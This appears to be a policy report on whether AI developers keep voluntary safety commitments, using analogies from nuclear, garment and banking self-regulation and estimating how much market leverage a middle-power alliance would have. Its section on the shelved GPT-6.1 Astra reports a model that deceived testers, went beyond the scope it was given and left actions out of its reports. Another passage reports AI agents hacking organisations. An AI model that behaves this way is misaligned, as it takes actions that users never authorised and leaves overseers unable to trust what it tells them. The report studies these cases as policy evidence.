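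These figures cannot show how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every operator joined, so there are no American non-members to compare. The NRC also tightened its own rules after the accident, and the companies had decades to learn how to run their reactors. Time in operation mainly measures reliability, which overlaps with safety because a badly maintained reactor tends to break down. But a plant can run without interruption while a rare and serious danger goes unnoticed.

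INPO also had unusual advantages. *Hostages of Each Other*, Rees's book and the main study of the organisation, takes its title from the industry's belief that an accident at one plant would threaten every plant. King and Lenox cite Rees's observation that regulation limited competition between the companies, so they lost little by sharing what they knew. Good practice also paid for itself. An INPO executive told Camacho that recovering from even a simple emergency shutdown costs about $10 million.

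Frontier AI has some of these features. It has few leading companies, and a catastrophe at one of them could bring strict laws for all. But the companies compete fiercely, and after a smaller failure at one developer, customers may switch to another instead of giving up on AI. A safety measure that makes a model more dependable could pay for itself, as such measures do in reactors, but one that prevents a rare misuse probably would not, because most of the harm would fall on people outside the company.

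INPO also has the backing of a regulator, the NRC. If INPO discovers that a member has broken federal rules and the member does not report it, INPO must make sure that the NRC finds out. King and Lenox note that INPO had twice passed its assessments to the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the NRC the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The public sees very little of this because INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly. Outsiders therefore have to trust INPO, the insurer and the NRC.

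Newer companies are less convinced that they should join INPO. Camacho found that only one of the nine companies in a US government pilot programme for advanced reactors belonged to INPO's programme for suppliers, and one other hoped to join within the year. An adviser to Aalo Atomics, another of the nine, said it was too early to commit fully without knowing how the NRC would oversee small reactors. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, calls INPO's inspections "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does" and has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify plans for fewer government inspections. If the NRC inspects less while new companies remain outside INPO, the voluntary system will lose part of what made it work.

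Clothing companies that bought from Bangladesh agreed to safety commitments that unions could enforce. In April 2013, Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka that housed several garment factories, collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people. Within weeks, international brands and two global union federations began signing the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. No law required a brand to sign, but more than 200 eventually did. Each brand agreed to let independent engineers inspect its suppliers' factories, to help make repairs affordable, and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make repairs. If a brand broke these promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the decision.

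The unions used this power in 2016 to bring cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. Both brands settled, one for more than $2 million. The Accord covered about 1,600 factories, and by the end of its first five years it reported that they had fixed more than 80% of the hazards found in the initial inspections.

Arbitration may not be the only reason factories made repairs. Walmart, Gap and other mostly North American companies set up a rival scheme that gave unions no comparable power, and it too reported that its factories had made most of their repairs. Both schemes threatened to cut off factories that refused, and a factory that sold mainly to these brands would have lost most of its sales, so q and s were both high for the factory. Arbitration made it harder for brands to abandon their promise once public attention had moved on.

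An alliance on AI could copy this arrangement. Developers would be free to sign, but the agreement would name someone who could bring a claim and a tribunal that could decide it. The unions in Bangladesh were good enforcers because their members worked in the buildings. Governments could bring claims under an AI agreement, although a government that also wants a developer to build a data centre in its country might hesitate to do so. Persuading developers to sign is the harder problem. The brands signed within weeks of a disaster, after news coverage had shown their labels.

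In King's view, set out in Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, successful programmes use pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation to discipline members, they evaluate compliance clearly and impartially, often through third parties, and they have a forum for changing the rules. Responsible Care had such a forum in the 1990s but lacked third-party checks, though King and Lenox noted that it was moving towards outside verification by the end of the decade.

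### How non-binding texts came to bind banks

Advocates of AI standards often look to finance, where governments have turned documents with no legal force into rules that almost every bank obeys. The G7 created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 to set standards against money laundering. Its recommendations are not a treaty, and a country that ignores them breaks no international law. The pressure comes through several steps:

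1. Officials from other countries assess whether a government has put the recommendations into law and enforces them.
2. FATF publishes lists of the countries that fall short. For the worst cases, such as Iran and North Korea, it calls on other governments to take protective measures.
3. Banks elsewhere examine payments to and from a listed country more closely, or stop handling them, because their own regulators could fine them for a mistake.
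4. Trade and investment become more expensive for the listed country, so its government has a strong reason to change the law.
5. The new law then binds the country's own banks.

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision brings together central banks and bank regulators to agree on standards, such as how much capital a bank must hold against losses. Its decisions have no legal force, but its members write them into national rules. Under Basel III, the standards drawn up after the 2008 financial crisis, a bank needs high-quality capital worth at least 4.5% of its assets, weighted by risk, plus a buffer of 2.5%. A bank that dips into the buffer faces limits on paying dividends, and one that falls below the minimum could lose its licence.

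For these reasons Brookings considers that neither set of standards was voluntary in practice. FATF could have a country blacklisted in the financial markets, and national regulators enforced Basel III. Brookings wants any AI standard from the G7 to have comparable enforcement, and regards a standard with only voluntary compliance as no more than a suggestion. (It also credits G7 leaders with creating the Basel Committee after 2008, but central bank governors from the Group of Ten had set it up in 1974.)

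The argument is right about finance, but a middle-power alliance would find it hard to achieve the same result. The governments behind FATF and the Basel Committee included the United States and hosted most of the world's main financial centres. A country that lost access to their banks had few alternatives, so q and s were both large. These governments also regulated their own banks and could enforce the rules directly. Middle powers have no such authority over the companies that train frontier models.

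Middle powers do regulate many of the companies that use large developers' models. FATF rarely deals directly with a bank in a listed country, because foreign banks apply the pressure for it. Similarly, a dozen governments could tell their own banks, hospitals and telecoms companies to buy only models that had passed certain tests. A developer could still ignore the standard, but it would lose those customers. How much business it would lose depends on the market term, q·s·M, and on whether the members would accept losing access to the best models.

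### The case for leaving standards to the market

Some scholars think a standard needs less force than this. Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, argue that private standards are the most promising way to govern AI. They accept that such standards are non-binding and that industry can capture the process, but they think good design and government support can manage both problems. They also argue that private standards should be compared with regulation as it exists, including its delays and mistakes, rather than rejected for falling short of an ideal that no government could achieve either.

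Mueller and Yoo see four main advantages in private standards. Companies can try competing versions and keep the best. The standards draw on the expertise of people who build the technology, can change faster than legislation, and cross borders more easily. Governments, they add, have often chosen technical standards badly. In the 1990s the US government promoted the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that would have let the police read private messages. Few people adopted it, and the government abandoned it within a few years, after a researcher found serious flaws. By contrast, Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth in the market for connecting devices to local networks because it had better range and speed.

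AI safety standards lack two features that lead companies to follow the Wi-Fi standard. A laptop maker benefits greatly from following the Wi-Fi standard because it wants its laptops to connect to other companies' equipment. It also gains nothing by cheating, because a laptop that doesn't follow the standard won't connect. With an AI safety standard, the developer pays for the tests while much of the benefit goes to strangers, and customers can't tell from using a model whether the developer tested it properly.

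Competition between standards could favour lax ones if customers and insurers can't tell them from strict ones, because a developer will then choose the certificate that costs least. In the oil industry, API's standards drifted towards what most companies already did, even without pressure from rival standards. Competition works better when buyers are well informed. Ford could insist on a particular certificate, and a government could do the same if it employed people who understood the tests. Mueller and Yoo's case therefore depends a good deal on the government support they call for.

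Their point about speed is stronger, because AI changes quickly and detailed rules for today's models may be obsolete within a year or two. But the industries that write private standards are themselves partly responsible for slow regulation. The United Kingdom began to require comprehensive safety management on offshore rigs after a disaster in 1988. American regulators tried to do the same in the early 2000s, but the American Petroleum Institute (API) resisted, preferring voluntary practices. The US government did not announce a mandatory system until 2010, after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill.

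None of the industry studies compares private standards with government regulation. ISO 14001 helped companies obey laws that regulators were already enforcing, and INPO worked alongside the NRC. Responsible Care also operated under environmental law, but its members improved no faster than other companies. The evidence therefore supports using private standards alongside regulation, provided that outsiders check compliance. It offers much less support for using them instead of regulation. A middle-power alliance would be using them that way wherever its members had no binding rules for frontier developers.

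## Have AI developers kept their voluntary commitments?

Most of the large AI developers have published the documents they promised. They have a worse record on promises that could delay or stop a product's release, and several have rewritten those promises. Outsiders have had time to check the main commitments. Fifteen companies made eight commitments to the White House in 2023, and Apple joined them a year later. In May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, nine of which had also made the White House commitments.

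### The White House commitments of 2023

The companies told the White House that they would:

1. attack their own models before release to find dangerous behaviour, a practice known as red-teaming, and bring in outsiders to do the same
2. share information about risks with governments and with one another
3. protect unreleased model weights from theft
4. reward outsiders who report vulnerabilities
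5. help people recognise AI-generated sound and images
6. publish what their models can and cannot do, and how they tested them
7. research the risks that AI poses to society
8. develop AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer

The White House set up no system for monitoring the commitments, so Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) built one in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each using the original wording, and applied them to all 16 companies. A company earned a point if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

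The companies averaged just over half of the available points (52% according to the published abstract, 53.3% according to the results section). OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off.

The scores varied widely between commitments. All 16 companies described their models' capabilities, which they would have done anyway to sell them. The average score for securing model weights was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero. This gap is serious because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, meeting two of the three indicators each, and only Anthropic disclosed a programme for detecting threats from its own staff. Half of the companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reports. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public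 information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models.

The commitment to label AI-generated sound and images had the highest average, 92%, partly because companies that made no models for generating them passed automatically. The eight companies that did make such models averaged 84%, which is still the best result for any commitment.

Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0%, compared with 44.6% for those that signed in September. Wang and colleagues doubt that the extra two months explain the gap, since both groups had more than 15 months to publish evidence. They suggest that the commitments were a better fit for the early signatories' existing business practices. The scores support this, as six of the seven early signatories belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the largest developers, and those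 six averaged 74.4%. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7%. Signing early therefore seems to matter less than being a large developer with safety staff and a habit of publishing. Some of the later signatories also develop few models of their own, so a promise to protect model weights hardly applied to them.

### What the scores leave out

The study measures disclosure, and a company's conduct may be better or worse than its documents suggest. A developer with excellent security could score zero if it disclosed nothing about its protections. Withholding such information is sometimes sensible, since a detailed description of how a company guards its model weights would help someone trying to steal them. Only the sixth commitment, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything.

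A company could also earn points for weak measures. Meta received the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organisations, even though the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even when the company's other actions undermined those steps, because the commitments' wording was too vague to support a stricter test.

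Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, published a year after the first companies signed, gives similar examples. Google, Microsoft and Meta all paid outsiders for reporting bugs, as promised, but excluded jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safeguards. OpenAI tested GPT-4o before launch, but reportedly rushed through the tests in a week, and a whistleblower said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, judged that most companies were technically meeting most of the commitments, often weakly.

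The scores also cannot show that the White House changed what companies did. Nobody has compared signatories with other developers before and after July 2023, as King and Lenox did for the chemical industry's programme. That comparison would be difficult because nearly all the leading American developers signed. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done about it and whether they would have done it anyway.

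### The Seoul commitments and who met the deadline

The Seoul commitments were more specific and had a deadline. The archived text, AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), contains eight numbered undertakings. Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable and explain what the company would do if a model reached one. In the extreme case, the company would not develop or deploy the model.

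The companies choose their own thresholds, so this last promise is less strict than it sounds. They also reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, as long as they published their reasons, so a company that raises a threshold and explains why has still kept the promise.

METR, a research nonprofit that evaluates AI models, keeps a list of the signatories, which grew to 20 after four more companies joined. Sorting the companies in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* by where they are based gives the following picture for the end of 2025:

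| Home | Signatories | Published a framework | Published something narrower | Published nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 11 | 9 | IBM | Inflection |
| Middle powers | 6 | Cohere, G42, Naver | Samsung | Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute |
| China | 3 | 0 | None | 01.AI, MiniMax, Zhipu |

Only half of the companies based in middle powers published a full framework. Samsung's framework covers only AI that runs on its devices, even though South Korea hosted the summit. The Technology Innovation Institute, which belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, published no framework. An alliance of middle powers would struggle to persuade Californian companies to follow a standard that its members' own companies ignored.

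The deadline seems to have prompted companies to publish. All twelve frameworks existed by March 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and several companies published theirs within days of the Paris summit. xAI met the deadline with only a draft, which it did not replace until August. The effect did not last, and none of the companies that had missed the deadline caught up during 2025. By mid-2026, Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no framework, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had never promised one, had none either.

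### How good the frameworks are

A company that promised to publish a safety framework has kept that promise even if the framework is poor. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which assesses all twelve frameworks, finds many of the commitments in them so vague that readers cannot predict what a company would do or tell afterwards whether it kept them. For instance, nobody could prove that a developer had broken a promise to apply "appropriate" safeguards.

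The same assessment estimates that a company that copied its peers' best practice on every point would score 54%, compared with a current median of about 18%. Companies could improve a great deal by copying measures that a competitor has already adopted, so technical difficulty cannot be the main reason for the low scores.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger safeguards against extreme risks, asks a panel of experts to grade developers about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index* (December 2025) credited Meta and xAI with meaningful steps, but the panel found gaps in both companies' frameworks. Meta defined its thresholds by the harm a model could cause, but would act only at a very high level of risk. xAI set numerical thresholds without specifying what would happen if a model crossed one.

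In July 2026, the panel's seven members gave Anthropic's framework the highest grade, a B-. OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and DeepSeek and Mistral failed. The grades depend on the judgement of reviewers who want companies to do more, so they mean less than the specific faults. For example, the Future of Life Institute could not establish which internal body at Google DeepMind, if any, could halt a release without senior executives' agreement. It also noted that OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisers.

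### When companies rewrote their own policies

In February 2025, days before the Paris summit, OpenAI set out a fairly clear rule for releasing models. It could release only those whose risks it scored "medium" or below after applying safeguards, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). Less than ten weeks later, the company replaced the framework that contained this rule.

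Under the new version, described in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI can release a highly capable model once safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal group of safety leaders advises on whether they do, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision. Readers can no longer point to a score that rules out a release, as they could under the old rule. The new rule is not obviously laxer, though, because OpenAI also assigned the old scores.

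OpenAI also removed persuasion from the risks covered by the framework, including a model's ability to spread political disinformation. It said it now tracked only risks that met five criteria, including that the harm be severe and either instantaneous or irreversible, and that it would handle persuasion through other policies. Critics quoted by Fortune (2025) objected that OpenAI had made a required test optional.

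The most important change was that OpenAI "may adjust" its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment, check that this did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. These conditions limit how far OpenAI could lower its requirements, but if every developer adopted a similar clause, one careless release would allow all the others to lower theirs.

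METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy between September 2023 and late 2026, five of them from 2026. The third major version, in February 2026, weakened Anthropic's commitment to pause on its own if it could not make a model safe enough. Anthropic argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development. The Future of Life Institute says that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have also weakened or dropped such pledges, and that some of the four companies have made their restraint depend on what competitors do.

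Anthropic's reason is partly persuasive. A company that pauses alone loses customers, and may do little to reduce the total risk if its competitors catch up within months. A common standard is supposed to solve this problem, so Anthropic's retreat can be read as an argument for an alliance as well as a warning to it. In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and the head of Google DeepMind all endorsed the option of a joint slowdown, but only on conditions that would be hard to meet: companies in several countries, including China, would have to stop at the same time on terms that everyone could verify. None of them defined what would trigger a slowdown. OpenAI has since promised to help build voluntary industry standards "with or without government support", and to advocate international approaches to deciding when development should slow or stop.

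Commercial opportunity explains some other reversals. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta once banned military uses of their models, but all four began to seek defence work between 2024 and 2026.

Not every rewrite has made a policy weaker. In August 2026, OpenAI overhauled its safety controls after its AI agents hacked several organisations, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*, the company considered its original framework, written largely in December 2023, obsolete for models that can hack on their own. It had stopped its largest training run for such models and would not say when it would resume.

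OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* had required this kind of caution since April 2025, because it requires safeguards for models with "critical" capabilities even during development. The company therefore followed its own policy, at considerable sacrifice. The attack was probably the main reason, but OpenAI also faced political pressure. Just over a week earlier, TechSpot noted, Senator Bernie Sanders had threatened Senate action against companies that refused to slow down.

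### Practices that spread without a law

Safety frameworks are the best example of a practice that spread before any law required it. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic published the first framework that September. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed before the Seoul summit, and nine more companies published theirs in the ten months after the summit.

Many companies published their safety frameworks just before the Paris summit, and their shared promise to publish by a public deadline explains that timing better than regulation does. Companies may have been preparing for the EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, but its duties for general-purpose models began to apply only a year later. Commercial interest does not explain publication well either, because few customers choose a model by reading its developer's safety framework.

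Law seems to explain more of what has happened since. In May 2026, OpenAI published a separate governance framework to show how its practices matched California's new law and the EU's code of practice. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had also published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. Legislators could copy from the documents that companies had published voluntarily, and the laws they passed then gave companies a reason to keep those documents up to date.

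Published reports on individual models are often called system cards or model cards. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in March 2023, four months before the White House commitments, so those commitments cannot have started the practice. These reports are also partly advertising. A company gains much more from publishing impressive results on coding or science than from publishing evidence that its model can deceive people.

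Developers' safety reporting is weakest on timing. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 but did not publish its system card until August. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published the model card about three weeks later, saying it considered the release experimental. People were using both models before outsiders could read the safety results. A standard could easily fix this by requiring developers to publish the report on the day of release and by defining "release" to include experimental versions.

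Government testing also began late. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By the following April, three had not given the British AI Safety Institute the access they had promised, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. But in August 2024 OpenAI signed an agreement with the American institute, and it reported that the British and American governments had both evaluated its o1-preview and o1 models. No law required this, but the companies had reasons to cooperate besides their commitment. They gained free expertise on subjects such as biological weapons, and goodwill from governments that might later regulate them.

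Companies occasionally keep promises that cost them a great deal. Anthropic objected to autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance, so it refused the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of its model and lost the contract. No shared standard required it to refuse. Concern for its reputation with staff and customers may have been part of the reason, but conviction seems the simplest explanation. But the company cannot easily check how customers use its model. When journalists asked about a strike in Iran that reportedly killed around 120 children, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, conceded that he did not know how the armed forces had used the model.

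### Why OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI gave the clearest recent example of restraint on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) reported that the company had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex. Saachi Jain, who leads safety systems at OpenAI, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had shown high levels of deception and had gone beyond what testers asked without checking back for instructions.

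Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*, reported that GPT-6.1 Astra had performed worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. One tested whether the model stayed within the scope its user had authorised, and the other whether it accurately reported what it had done. When asked to tidy a folder of invoices, an AI agent that fails the first evaluation might also change the payment settings, and one that fails the second might leave that change out of its summary.

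A shared standard is the least likely explanation for the decision. The Seoul commitments set no limit on deception, and OpenAI chose both the tests and the pass mark. At most, those commitments and the frameworks that followed made it normal for a company to test a model and hold it back if it failed.

Commercial interest explains more. Businesses are unlikely to trust an agent that exceeds its instructions and hides what it has done, and another incident like the attack on Hugging Face would have been very damaging. OpenAI also stood to lose relatively few sales by waiting, because it had other new products to sell. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier that month and two further models the week before (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

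The law may also have contributed. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and OpenAI's governance framework covers loss of control over a model. Releasing a model that had failed such tests could therefore have created a legal risk as well as a commercial one. Outsiders cannot tell how much each reason mattered.

The case shows that a leading developer will cancel a planned release over its own safety results, but not how often companies do so. The public learned of this decision because the *Wall Street Journal* reported it, and nobody outside the companies knows how many models they have released after similar results.

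### Which promises companies keep

Sorting the promises by cost, and by how easily an outsider can check them, makes the record easier to explain:

| Promise | Cost of keeping it | Can outsiders check? | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describe a model's capabilities | Almost nothing | Yes | All 16 White House signatories did |
| Publish a safety framework | Low | Yes, though quality is harder to judge | 12 of 20 Seoul signatories did |
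| Reward outsiders for reporting flaws | Moderate | Yes, from the published terms | Half of the 16 scored zero, and some programmes excluded jailbreaks |
| Let governments test a model before release | Moderate, mainly in time | The testers can | Late at first, then kept by some |
| Secure model weights | High | Barely | 11 of 16 disclosed nothing that earned a point; actual security unknown |
| Pause if a model is too dangerous | Very high | Only if the thresholds are precise | Four leading developers weakened or dropped the pledge |

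The consequences of breaking a commitment seem to matter more than whether the public can see the breach. Anyone can see that Mistral has published no framework, and developers posted online the documents in which they weakened their pledges to pause. Public criticism followed in both cases, but it did not hurt the companies enough to change their minds. Checking whether developers keep a promise therefore does little unless a customer, an insurer or a government acts on the result.

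Even among the promises that are easier to keep, companies tend to deliver what outsiders can count, such as a document or a bug-bounty programme, and put less effort into what is hard to measure, such as whether the document would ever stop a release. An alliance that asked only for more documents would probably get them from most large developers. A promise to delay or withhold a profitable model is much harder to secure, because the alliance would have to make breaking it worse for the developer than keeping it.

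## How much leverage would a dozen countries have together?

A dozen middle powers would probably account for a tenth to a fifth of a leading American developer's revenue. This estimate is rough because developers do not publish their AI sales by country. A market of that size is worth some expense to keep, but the group would have too little leverage if many members left.

### How big the market is

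Anthropic is the easiest developer to measure because it disclosed its finances when it filed to list its shares in 2026, and it publishes data on where people use its Claude models. About a third of its 2025 revenue came from outside the United States, according to a Chinese newswire item, 东方财富网's *Anthropic IPO文件显示 Anthropic 2025年约三分之一营收来自美国以外市场* (2026). Use is much more international, with Americans accounting for only 21.6% of activity on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, according to Anthropic's *Geography*. These figures imply that, relative to Claude.ai activity, Anthropic's revenue is about seven times as high in the United States as abroad.

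Part of that gap exists because Claude.ai doesn't include the many businesses that connect Claude to their own software and pay by volume. Subscriptions brought in less than 20% of revenue in 2025. Still, an alliance that judged its importance by its number of users rather than the revenue they bring in would badly overestimate it.

For a plausible group of twelve, take the ten countries on the Astralis Foundation's list of middle powers and add India and Brazil. Wanyoike (2026), in *Where people use Claude AI the most*, gives 2025 shares of Claude.ai use for nine of them, and the rest is arithmetic:

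- India had 7.2%, Brazil, Japan and South Korea 3.7% each, the United Kingdom 3.2% and Australia 1.9%. Together they had 23.4%.
- Germany, France and Canada each had between 2.1% and 2.6%, which brings the total to 30% or 31%.
- The Netherlands, Switzerland and Singapore fell outside the top ten, so each had less than Australia. They add at most another 6 points.
- A third of revenue spread over 78.4% of use means that each 1% of use abroad corresponds, on average, to about 0.43% of revenue.

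Anthropic (2026) found that adoption rises with income per head, and Germany and France produce about two-fifths of the European Union's output. If use in the other 25 member states is proportional to their output, the EU as a whole accounts for 10% to 13% of total use.

| Group | Share of Claude.ai use | Rough share of Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|---|
| The nine members outside the EU | 26–30% | 11–13% |
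| Those nine plus France, Germany and the Netherlands | 30–37% | 13–16% |
| Those nine plus all 27 EU states | 36–43% | 15–18% |

The true revenue shares could be higher, because most of these countries are richer than the average foreign market and their companies probably pay more. They cannot exceed a third, because that is the share of revenue Anthropic earns abroad. India's figure is the least certain. According to Anthropic, India's share of Claude.ai use had fallen to 5.8% in November 2025. Without India, the weight of the group of twelve falls by about a fifth.

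OpenAI looks similar, with an even larger role for India. TechRepublic's *India Hits 100M Weekly ChatGPT Users, Becoming OpenAI's Second-Largest Market* reports that about one in eight of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users lived in India in early 2026. According to Airefs web-traffic figures for October 2026, India, Brazil, Japan and Canada together account for 24% of ChatGPT's visitors, compared with 18% for the United States. However, most new users abroad choose the free version or an $8 plan. India also matters for business sales, since it is among the top five countries for users of OpenAI's developer interface, according to OpenAI's *How India uses ChatGPT*.

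These shares look smaller when compared with developers' reliance on a few companies. Anthropic's five largest customers supplied about 25% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, so they probably mattered more to it than twelve countries would. Amazon, Google and other distributors handled about 47% of its sales in 2025. This reliance on distributors could help an alliance, because the cloud companies have offices and contracts in every member country, where governments could present conditions to them.

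Google is different because most of its foreign revenue comes from advertising. Its parent company, Alphabet, earns about half its revenue outside the United States, but a government that closed its market to Gemini, Google's AI model, would not restrict the advertising business too unless it was prepared for a much larger dispute.

### What the market is worth in a negotiation

A developer weighs this business against the cost of complying, C. The market term in the earlier inequality, q·s·M, is the profit it can expect to lose by ignoring the standard. Suppose, purely for illustration, that:

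- the developer's yearly profit, M, is $10 billion
- each country supplies 2% of it, so s is 0.02 per member
- the developer sees a 30% chance that the members will really shut it out, so q is 0.3
- complying costs $300 million a year, and brings no benefit apart from keeping the market.

One country acting alone puts 0.3 × 0.02 × $10 billion at risk, or $60 million. No developer would spend $300 million to protect that. Twelve countries put $720 million at risk, and complying becomes the cheaper choice. The estimates from Claude.ai suggest a share nearer 1.2% per country, which makes the calculation tighter:

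| Members | Expected loss at 2% each | Expected loss at 1.2% each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60 million | $36 million |
| 5 | $300 million | $180 million |
| 9 | $540 million | $324 million |
| 12 | $720 million | $432 million |

At 2% each, the two sides are equal with five members, so the alliance needs at least six. At 1.2% each, it needs at least nine, so an alliance of twelve would be too small if four members left.

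Departures could also reduce the alliance's leverage more than the table suggests. If four of the twelve countries left, the developer would probably doubt the other eight. If q fell from 0.3 to 0.15, eight members at 2% each would put only $240 million at risk, less than the cost of complying. The same thing could happen without any country formally leaving if a few members made it clear that they would never cut off a model their hospitals used.

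Each government has a reason to leave, too. If enough others remain to hold the developer to the standard, a country that drops out still gets the safer model, and the developer may reward it with a data centre. If seven of the twelve governments reason this way, only five remain. The alliance therefore needs to give members something that non-members cannot have, such as access to the full test results. The size of the members that leave also matters. By the estimates above, the EU would supply about 5% of the developer's profit, worth $150 million in this example, so losing it would reduce the alliance's leverage about as much as losing four smaller members at 1.2% each.

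The assumed compliance cost is plausible if the standard delays a launch. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or about $5.7 billion a month. If a new model would have raised sales by 5%, launching it a month late would cost about $280 million in revenue.

The profit figure is harder to defend, because Anthropic made an operating loss of $1.26 billion in the first nine months of the year and so had no profit to lose. M has to stand for what a developer expects to earn once its business matures, and investors who valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May clearly expect it to earn a lot.

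Even expected profit may understate what Anthropic stands to lose. The company has committed to about $895 billion of future purchases and leases, mostly for computing, and nearly $70 billion of that falls due within a year, according to Sacra. It would still owe that money if Japan closed its market, so it would lose most of the revenue from Japan while keeping most of the cost. But computing capacity is scarce. Anthropic spent $5 billion on expensive short-term capacity in the third quarter, and it could serve Americans with whatever capacity Japan no longer needed.

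Fast growth also weakens the threat. Anthropic's revenue rose 47% between the second quarter and the third. At that pace, a company that lost 15% of its sales would regain its previous revenue within six weeks, although it would still miss out on growth in the markets it had exited. The alliance would have more leverage over a developer whose home market was nearly saturated.

### Would compliance spread abroad?

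If a developer complies in the member countries, whether people elsewhere benefit depends on how easily it can limit compliance to those countries. Schwab and colleagues summarise two opposing views. Christoph (2026) expects developers to vary only the paperwork by country, while Iradukunda (2025) points to measures in the EU's code of practice that apply to the model itself.

Christoph and Iradukunda disagree less than they seem to. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where a requirement to reduce risks may eventually force changes to the model. But the EU would have to specify such requirements early enough to affect development. Iradukunda's argument covers only companies that sign the code. They mainly differ on how much a safety standard will change models rather than documents, and whoever drafts the standard can influence that.

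| Requirement | Can a developer limit it to member countries? | Whose argument fits |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential risk report to regulators | Easily | Christoph |
| Age checks or labels on AI-generated images | Easily, by the user's location | Christoph |
| Filters that screen questions and answers | Fairly easily, because they sit outside the model | Mostly Christoph |
| Testing before the model goes on sale in member countries | Yes, by launching elsewhere first | Christoph |
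| Testing before the model goes on sale anywhere | No | Iradukunda |
| Training the model to refuse dangerous requests | Only by maintaining a second model | Iradukunda |
| Protecting the model's weights from theft | No, because a thief needs only one copy | Iradukunda |

The two rows on testing differ by a few words in the standard. Under the looser wording, a developer could launch in the United States in March, send the model to the alliance's testers, and launch in Canada in April. The testers would find any dangerous fault a month after millions of people had started using the model.

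Events support both arguments. In March 2023, Italy's data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks. The service returned with a form that let people across Europe object to the use of their data for training, and an age confirmation for users in Italy. By enforcing a binding law, one mid-sized country changed a leading developer's behaviour, but OpenAI limited much of the change to Europe. Meta took a third course in July 2024, announcing that it would withhold from the EU its next model for handling images as well as text, citing unpredictable regulation.

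Developers can also vary safeguards without retraining. According to Sacra, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 use the same underlying model, but Mythos has different safeguards and is open only to approved customers in fields such as cybersecurity. A developer could vary safeguards by country in the same way, which weakens Iradukunda's point for any measure that doesn't change the model's weights.

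The US order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend access for everyone because the company could not separate its users by nationality. A rule based on customers' location would have been easier to apply. The episode suggests that rules spread furthest when they depend on something a developer cannot easily see.

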